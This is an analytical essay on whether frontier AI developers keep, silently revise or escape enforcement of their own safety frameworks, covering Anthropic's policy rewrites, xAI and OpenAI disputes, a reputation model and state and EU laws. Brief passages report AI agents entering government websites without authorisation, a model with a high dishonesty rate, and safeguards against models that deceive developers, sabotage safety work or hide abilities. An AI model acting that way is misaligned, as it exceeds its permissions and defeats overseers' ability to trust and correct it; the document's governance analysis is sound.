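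No independent reviewer examined the August report either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not. Anthropic asked one of its own Claude models to compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The model's review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but criticized one part as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected to the company's complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. That was unusually open, but a review by a company's own model does not replace an independent audit.

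### Missing reports and disputed wording

xAI provides the case closest to an open breach. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, although it had undertaken in its framework to share evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites this as an example of a company failing to follow through.

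xAI's framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out, and the company published the final version in August, so xAI could argue that it had not yet bound itself. This defence is less convincing because the draft contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability and which xAI left out of the final version. If xAI had meant to keep to the draft, it would at least have had to explain this.

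Whether a late or missing report is a breach also depends on which document contains the promise. The SaferAI researchers found that Google DeepMind's framework contained no commitment to publish evaluation results, only an aim to inform the authorities in some dangerous cases. If Google DeepMind released a model in March and published the safety results in May, the delay would therefore not breach the framework. It might still breach Google's commitment to the White House to report publicly on its models, including on its safety tests.

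Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a group of selected partners. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the company violated the policy under most plausible readings. The opposing view is that a release to selected partners is not public.

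Both readings are possible, but the purpose of the clause favours the critic's at least slightly. If the aim is to tell people about new dangers before a model spreads, giving the model to many outside organisations seems like the sort of event that should trigger the duty. But Anthropic could have written "any external deployment" and didn't, so a lenient reading is not necessarily dishonest. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, saw real pressure on the company's judgement calls under its policy but did not think those calls unreasonable.

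OpenAI faces a similar complaint. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company did not publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control over AI, and may have broken Californian law as a result (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Commitments that labs kept

Labs have also kept some commitments that were burdensome. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards after tests triggered early warnings, or after they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold. Some of the models might have given beginners meaningful help in developing biological weapons. These cases are more significant than most because the evidence of danger was uncertain. A company looking for an excuse could have cited that uncertainty and released its model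 without the extra protections.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections show how a favourable verdict on a lab's compliance can change. In May 2025 the company switched on these stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its model had crossed the threshold for them. Anyone grading the company at the start of 2026 would have recorded this in its favour. The safeguards were on for ordinary customers, but at the time they were off for about 50,000 contractors.

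Another promise is easier to verify because it resulted in a public document. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy did not strictly require this, because Anthropic had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for a similar analysis, though it admitted that crossing it was increasingly hard to rule out. Anthropic also published its second Risk Report within six months of the first, as promised.

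Wang and colleagues studied some commitments that few companies could show they had met. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing safety information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

Other kept promises are weaker evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it had chosen the goals and decided for itself when it had met them. One goal was to launch some ambitious research projects, which is easier than stopping a profitable project.

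A cautious decision does not always show that a lab is following its framework. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) did not connect either decision to a clause in OpenAI's framework. The company had just disclosed that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced the delay. OpenAI may have been following its framework, responding to its researchers' concerns, protecting its reputation, or acting on a combination of these.

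### Why there is no compliance rate

Calculating how often labs keep their commitments would require a way to check each one and a list of all those that have fallen due, which nobody has. Many clauses apply only when a model reaches some level of danger, and the lab usually decides whether it has. A simple count would also give a test finished three days late the same weight as eleven months without a safeguard.

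The known cases are not a fair sample either. Anthropic appears in most of them, yet its framework scored highest in the SaferAI assessment and it came second in the White House study. It may have had more lapses than its competitors, but a simpler explanation is that it publishes more about its lapses. The Next Web noted that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking labs by the number of lapses they admit to would give them a reason not to look for any.

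## How commitments change when frameworks are rewritten

A developer that writes its own safety framework can change a commitment instead of breaking it. Suppose a lab has promised to stop training if its security falls behind its models, and its next model would put it in that position. Training that model would break the promise. But if the lab's board deletes the promise a month earlier, the lab can train the same model with the same security without a breach. Counting only breaches would therefore make a lab look fully compliant even if it rewrote each promise just before it became hard to keep.

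North remarked that a rule under pressure may be changed or simply go unenforced. In a country, these decisions usually fall to different people, since legislatures change laws while police and judges decide whether to enforce them. In a lab, largely the same few executives can make both decisions. North also pointed out that people make constitutions harder to change than ordinary rules. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a government that finds a clause inconvenient has to persuade many people who don't share that problem.

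Anthropic's policy is much easier to alter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has promised to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog, but the procedure requires no waiting period or special majority. The main downside of an amendment for the company is therefore damage to its reputation, which occurs only if people notice what has changed.

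### The pause clause before 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, compares this commitment with its replacement in version 2.0, from October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it could use quicker or simpler measures in the meantime. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, which said the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

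The promise to pause remained in 2024. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training any comparably capable model until it had met the ASL-3 security standard. But the policy also had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version broadened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

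Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed the policy for the research organisation GovAI and concluded that all of Anthropic's commitments had therefore been conditional in principle. But many readers had understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund criticised Anthropic for failing to correct them.

### What Anthropic put in its place

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It kept two narrower promises to delay a highly capable model, one for when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and one for when all of them have strong safety measures. It also removed the promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them.

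The rest of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for every developer. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, the two are similar. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and it expected to meet its recommendation continuously.

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself are much further apart for AI that automates AI research. It recommended that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. It thought this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to stop states from stealing a model's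 weights. Anthropic itself planned to run ambitious security research projects, keep and search detailed logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal attacks on its safeguards, and publish the findings with some outside review.

These plans mostly list activities, whereas the recommendation describes a result. A company could complete every activity and still be unable to argue that its model was safe. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that it could not, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

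The Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports were new in version 3.0, and Anthropic presented them as its way of staying accountable. It said it would try not to weaken a Roadmap goal merely because it could not achieve it, and it keeps past goals online. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal from February was to find ways around the company's own filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programmes it had run since April. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but the original wording and deadline are public, so readers could easily spot an unannounced change to either.

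In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on that comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic was supposed to stop under the old policy if it could not make the risk acceptable, but now it can usually continue if it explains why.

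### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said in its announcement that some of its original hopes had not been met. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and they took so long that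 stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Government action had also been slower than Anthropic hoped, and some future requirements looked impossible for one company to meet. RAND described its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its own higher safety levels mostly undefined, so it could have defined them to make compliance easy. It rejected this option because such definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose.

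Williams and Freund reported another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Removing that penalty should make the company's statements about its models more honest.

The later record is consistent with this. In November 2026 Anthropic reported meeting its threshold for automated AI research, by which time this no longer obliged it to stop. But critics can cite the same event, because the company had removed its general promise to pause about nine months before reporting that it had met one of its most serious thresholds. The report may have been easier to make because it had so few consequences.

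### The debate over the rewrite

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause attracts more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible warning, because a company loses money by pausing, and might have prompted others to act.

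GovAI's researchers also worried that the many developers who had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They argued that if the underlying problem was that no company could safely act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

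Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little to the existing danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, and that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

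This defence assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its word. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, which is partly why losing the clause worried them less than it worried others. But the obstacle to pausing was largely the company's own unwillingness to fall behind, and a promise kept only until it becomes burdensome was never worth much. The argument is a better reason for admitting that the promise was weak than for having made it.

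North's remark about rules under pressure clarifies the choice the company faced. If the pause clause was unlikely to be enforced, the realistic alternative to changing it was to leave it in the policy and ignore it. An open change helps outsiders by letting them know not to rely on the promise, but it also removes a clause that could have been enforced later, even after a period of neglect. Without the clause, employees who want a pause have to argue for it on its merits.

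On November 30, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new advanced models. This is weak evidence against the critics' prediction. The company held models back after removing its general promise to do so, but the pause Eadicicco reported covers general releases, which is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

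Amodei also wrote that the company had taken several voluntary steps in line with laws he was proposing, and hoped to formalise them over time. The conduct came first and the written rule may follow, as in North's account of merchants' customs that later became law. Without a written rule, outsiders could not have counted on the pause beforehand, as a promise is supposed to let them do.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

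Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It worked hardest on the threshold for automated AI research, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could mean either twice as much progress or researchers who were twice as productive.

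In version 3.1, from April 2, Anthropic chose the first meaning and gave an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because twice the input need not produce twice the output. Anthropic also added that models would meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

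In version 3.1, the threshold covered a doubling that Anthropic observed "or expect[ed]", whereas in version 3.0 it had depended on what a model could do. This small change became important later. Anthropic's November declaration rested on expectations about future models, as Zinner noted, and might not have been possible under the February wording. In this respect the amendment made the policy stricter, or at least made it apply sooner.

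Version 3.4, from July 8, by contrast made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research, but a shortage of chips halves it again, so that overall progress is no faster than before. This could have met the threshold under the April wording, because Anthropic compared actual progress with what it would expect without AI, but it does not under the July wording. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue at the same pace, and that it had meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That reading is sensible, but it allows AI to do much of the research without triggering the extra requirements.

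The other changes were also mixed. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, which reassures readers about the company's discretion but does not limit it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

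In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. The same revision narrowed access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the material was highly sensitive. The reason is plausible, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version is fair, and Anthropic had itself described employees who could read the full reports as a safeguard against excessive redaction.

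Anthropic's plans around the policy have kept changing since July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October 19 Roadmap included a new policy framework on how fast AI research should go, because rules about releasing dangerous models might not be enough.

### How much developers disclose about their revisions

Most readers rely on a developer's changelog or announcement instead of comparing two versions of a policy line by line. In a September 2026 study, Zhu measured how much such a reader would miss. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, then traced 710 instances of commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published more than one version.

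Zhu called a change material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn from the developer's own account that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

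Microsoft's revision of February 2026 shows why the study gives two answers. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which does not tell a reader that the reviews could now be half as frequent. The change is silent on the strict reading, because the changelog does not give its direction, but not on the lenient reading, because a reader would at least know where to look. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is a much bigger concession, but it counts as announced on either reading.

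Developers published accounts of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Of the 392 material changes in those pairs, 64% were silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one. The remaining four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
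| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

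Anthropic explained the removal of its pause clause at length, but version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, of which 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. The company's account did not mention, for instance, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to the separate document it wrote to comply with the law.

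Anthropic has also published the most informative accounts of its revisions. For version 2.2 and for each revision after 3.0, it released a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Anthropic said the revision from 3.0 to 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance, but Zhu traced it and found five material changes among 61 commitments. Four weakened commitments and one added a commitment. The redline showed all five changes, but on a strict reading, the changelog and the website entry did not mention two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, perhaps because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read.

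Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the traced material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Counting the 173 commitments that developers added as material changes too lowers the share to 48%. Neither percentage measures whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new promise to publish a report and a deleted promise to stop training each count as one change. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

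Developers were less clear about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thought this pattern fitted decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders one structure and works by another, but did not infer any intent to conceal. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

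On the lenient reading, the two rates are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. So developers left out weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely for a reader to tell which way the commitment had changed. Anthropic's version 3.0 showed hardly any difference even on the strict reading, and it had only four strengthenings, too few to conclude much from a difference had there been one.

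The study's biggest limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, its author. An AI model coded them first, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. AI models also did all the independent checks. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's revisions, although there is no sign that this favoured the company.

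The models' codings matched well on whether a change was material, but much less on whether a developer had announced it fully or only partly. On that question, agreement for the two models used as second coders was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient figure is especially sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%.

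The results also depend on what counts as one change. If a whole section of a framework counts as one change, and one clear announcement is enough to cover it, 49% of changes are silent on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. Zhu did not study comparable documents in other industries, so there is no way to tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at describing their revisions.

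## Who can enforce a lab's own safety rules

Whether a lab keeps, breaks or rewrites a safety commitment depends partly on the consequences of each choice, and on who is able and willing to impose them. The people best placed to notice a breach mostly work for the company that committed it. California can now fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but the fines are small, and the state does not appear to have announced any by early December 2026.

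### Four kinds of enforcement

North identifies four sources of enforcement: conscience, retaliation by the injured party, social disapproval, and a coercive third party, usually the state. They are not equally useful against a lab. If a lab promised to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then released one untested, an engineer might refuse to take part, colleagues or journalists might criticize the managers, and the state might fine the company. Retaliation would hardly work, because the injured party is the general public, and most people have no dealings with the lab and will never learn that it put them at risk. A rival could respond by skipping its own tests, but that would endanger the public again without hurting the first lab.

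North gave two reasons why enforcement usually falls short. Finding out that someone has broken an agreement costs money, and working out how badly costs more. Enforcers also have their own interests, which affect what they look for and how they respond to what they find.

Google's update of Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 illustrates the measurement problem. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Model Republic, which the Midas Project publishes, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on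 a new model. Outsiders could measure the product's abilities, but they could not tell which model it ran on.

Even when a breach is easy to see, somebody has to punish it. Whoever does so bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so people tend to leave it to each other. North concluded that a working system needs both a way for people to know when someone deserves punishment and a reason for somebody to carry it out.

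In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. A week later, as Model Republic recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for writing code. The threshold and the model's rate were both public, but nobody had a duty to act on the discrepancy.

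### When reputation is enough

A rule is self-enforcing if each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. A simple model from game theory gives the conditions under which reputation can make a rule self-enforcing.

Suppose a lab can make a one-time gain, G, by breaking a rule, such as the profit from releasing a model two months before its safeguards are ready. Others find out with probability p. The lab then loses L in every later period, because some customers leave, good researchers turn down its offers and officials stop believing it. The lab gives later losses less weight, multiplying a loss one period away by d (a number between 0 and 1), a loss two periods away by d², and so on.

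The expected loss is therefore p × (dL + d²L + d³L + …). The terms in brackets form a geometric series that adds up to dL/(1 − d), so the lab keeps the rule if

G ≤ p·d·L/(1 − d).

Suppose p = 0.8 and the gain is measured in units of one period's loss, so L = 1. If d = 0.9, the limit is 0.8 × 0.9/0.1 = 7.2, and the lab will keep the rule unless breaking it is worth more than about seven periods of damaged reputation. If d = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.8, and the same lab with the same critics will break the rule for about a ninth of the gain.

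The limit also falls when a broken promise is harder to detect. If d stays at 0.9 but the chance of detection drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the limit drops from 7.2 to 0.9. A patient lab whose promise outsiders can hardly check is therefore under about as little pressure as an impatient lab whose promise they can check easily. A lab gains a similar advantage by deleting a promise without saying so, since few people notice. Late discovery also weakens the pressure. One extra period before discovery multiplies the limit by d again, which lowers it from 7.2 to about 6.5 for the patient lab and from 0.8 to 0.4 for the impatient one.

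The weight d reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next period in which the lab's reputation still matters. Suppose a lab with d = 0.9 comes to believe that each year there is a four-in-nine chance that the race to build advanced AI will end. Its new weight is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. The race might end because one company's AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, or because governments take over the leading projects. A good reputation may then be of little use to the winner, or to losers with little left to protect. North argued more generally that repeated dealing keeps people honest only if they expect it to continue. G probably also rises when the race is nearly over, because a few months' lead could decide it.

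However, a lab that expects courts, governments and the public to examine its conduct after the race has a reason to behave better near the end, since L could then be very large. Which effect is stronger depends on what the lab's leaders expect the world to look like afterwards.

The model also treats the lab as one player. An executive who plans to leave next year may care much less about the company's future than its founders do, and a researcher whose name is on a safety report may care about it for decades. Some people would keep the rule whatever the values of G, L and p. Nobody has measured these values for any lab, so the formula is useful mainly for working out which changes would strengthen or weaken a promise.

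### Officers, boards and trustees

Anthropic has described its internal enforcers in more detail than most developers have. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to ensure that the safety work got enough resources and to receive complaints of noncompliance. The officer also shared the final decision on each Risk Report with the chief executive, so an employee who thought a decision had broken the policy might be complaining to one of the two people who had made it.

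Anthropic partly allowed for this by including a director among the recipients of complaints about the officer. If the company found that a complaint was true and involved a material safety risk, it had to tell the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public.

Anthropic was to pay a third party about once a year to check whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments, but not to assess "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that a report was late or had not reached the right people, but would not say whether releasing a model had been a mistake.

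The board normally learned of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer had approved it. A board can also dismiss the chief executive, which is a stronger power outside the policy but hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, before the company had a published safety framework. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. There was little doubt about the board's legal authority, but the board could not use it without risking the company.

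Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust addresses one of North's worries because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. It also said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees' power is therefore most secure when they don't seriously threaten what the stockholders want.

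Under the safety policy, the trustees must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. But company staff write the report, so they have considerable influence over how important the comparison looks. The trustees' power to demand an outside review could be more useful because they can use it regardless of the report's reasoning, though they did not use it for the August 2026 report.

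### Outside reviewers

Version 3.0 required an outside review only when a Risk Report both covered a "highly capable" model and had important information redacted. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers could have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also could not be related to, romantically involved with or living with Anthropic staff, and their income and reputation could not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

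The reviewers would see an almost complete version of the report and publish a written opinion on its evidence, its reasoning and the redactions. They would have to keep confidential information secret, but could otherwise criticise whatever they liked, including how Anthropic had treated them. Their access to information withheld from the public would deal with much of the measurement problem.

The timing limited what an outside review could do. Anthropic was to send the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and to ask for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer would already have approved the report. A damning review could embarrass the company and perhaps make it reconsider its decision, but could not stop it from going ahead. Anthropic said it would work towards finishing reviews before the board received the report.

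GovAI objected that the conditions for a review were too narrow and that Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose its own redactions. Anthropic answered that no well-established organisations existed to do this kind of work. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could do more to create them, because a firm promise to use reviewers would show demand for them. The narrow conditions may matter less now, since Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

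Anthropic also wrote that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were good enough. That would be third-party enforcement in North's full sense. A reviewer whom the company selects and whose advice it can decline is a much weaker version.

### Laws that enforce the labs' own documents

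California's SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, then makes those frameworks binding. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check what they claim. The approach suits a field in which companies have most of the expertise and officials don't yet know which rules would work.

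Large developers must also report serious incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about their risks and compliance. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, caps it at $1 million per violation, and allows only the Attorney General to sue for it. Members of the public, competitors and watchdog groups can complain if they think a lab has broken its framework, but they cannot sue the lab under this section.

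A million dollars is very little for such companies. Model Republic compares it with Anthropic's annual revenue rate, which was then approaching $20 billion, or a million dollars about every 26 minutes. In the reputation formula, a fine, F, adds p × F to the expected loss, which is hardly noticeable if an early release would gain the company tens of millions. Several violations could bring several fines, but the total would need to be large to matter next to the profits from a leading model.

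SB 53 may have more effect through the information it brings out than through its fines. North thought state enforcement worked best when formal rules made informal constraints more effective, and the law could do this by making breaches easier to find and riskier to lie about. Investors, large customers and prospective employees who don't care about a $1 million fine may care about a finding that the company misled the public.

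Whistleblowers are the most promising source of such information. Under SB 53, developers may not stop covered employees from disclosing what they know if the employees reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public or has violated the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Retaliation is illegal, and large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep whistleblowers informed (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). But a whistleblower who sues under SB 53 can win only a court order and lawyers' fees (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), so the law alone offers limited reassurance to employees who would risk their careers by speaking up. Other employment laws may offer more.

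Verification is also underdeveloped. The Midas Project complains that the law has no mechanism for independently verifying that a company followed its framework, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Qualified people are scarce and move between employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state emergency office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. North had this sort of situation in mind when he warned that enforcers have interests of their own, though none of these moves shows bias.

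A developer can also choose which promises to expose to enforcement. Model Republic criticises the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53, as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding protections attached to them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report, has defended the law's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for officials to set good standards. They may both be right, because a flexible law can be sensible and still give companies a reason to write modest frameworks.

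Comparing versions of the legal document is also difficult. Zhu found a changelog covering four versions of Anthropic's compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three older texts were no longer on the website that hosts the framework, so readers could not check Anthropic's account of what it had changed.

New York passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The main institutional difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An office with that one job may notice more than an attorney general who also handles matters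 such as housing and fraud. But the office will also answer to others, and it has not yet had a case because the law does not take effect until January 2027.

The original New York bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before the final amendments, Mondaq reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had announced limits of $1 million and $3 million instead. The maximum fines thus fell by about 90% before the bill became law. This is at least consistent with North's expectation that the players would influence the rules they play under.

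The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way. The act also extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it.

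| | Who enforces it | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General and a new state office | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million, as announced |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher |

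For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation. That is large enough to matter in the formula if the Commission detects violations and is willing to fine companies based in the United States. It does not appear to have fined any developer under these provisions yet.

The American laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place. If Congress agreed, the labs' frameworks could become voluntary again in the United States, even if their text stayed the same.

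### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch, and announced that the company was activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required protections against misalignment, meaning measures to catch such a model if it deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place.

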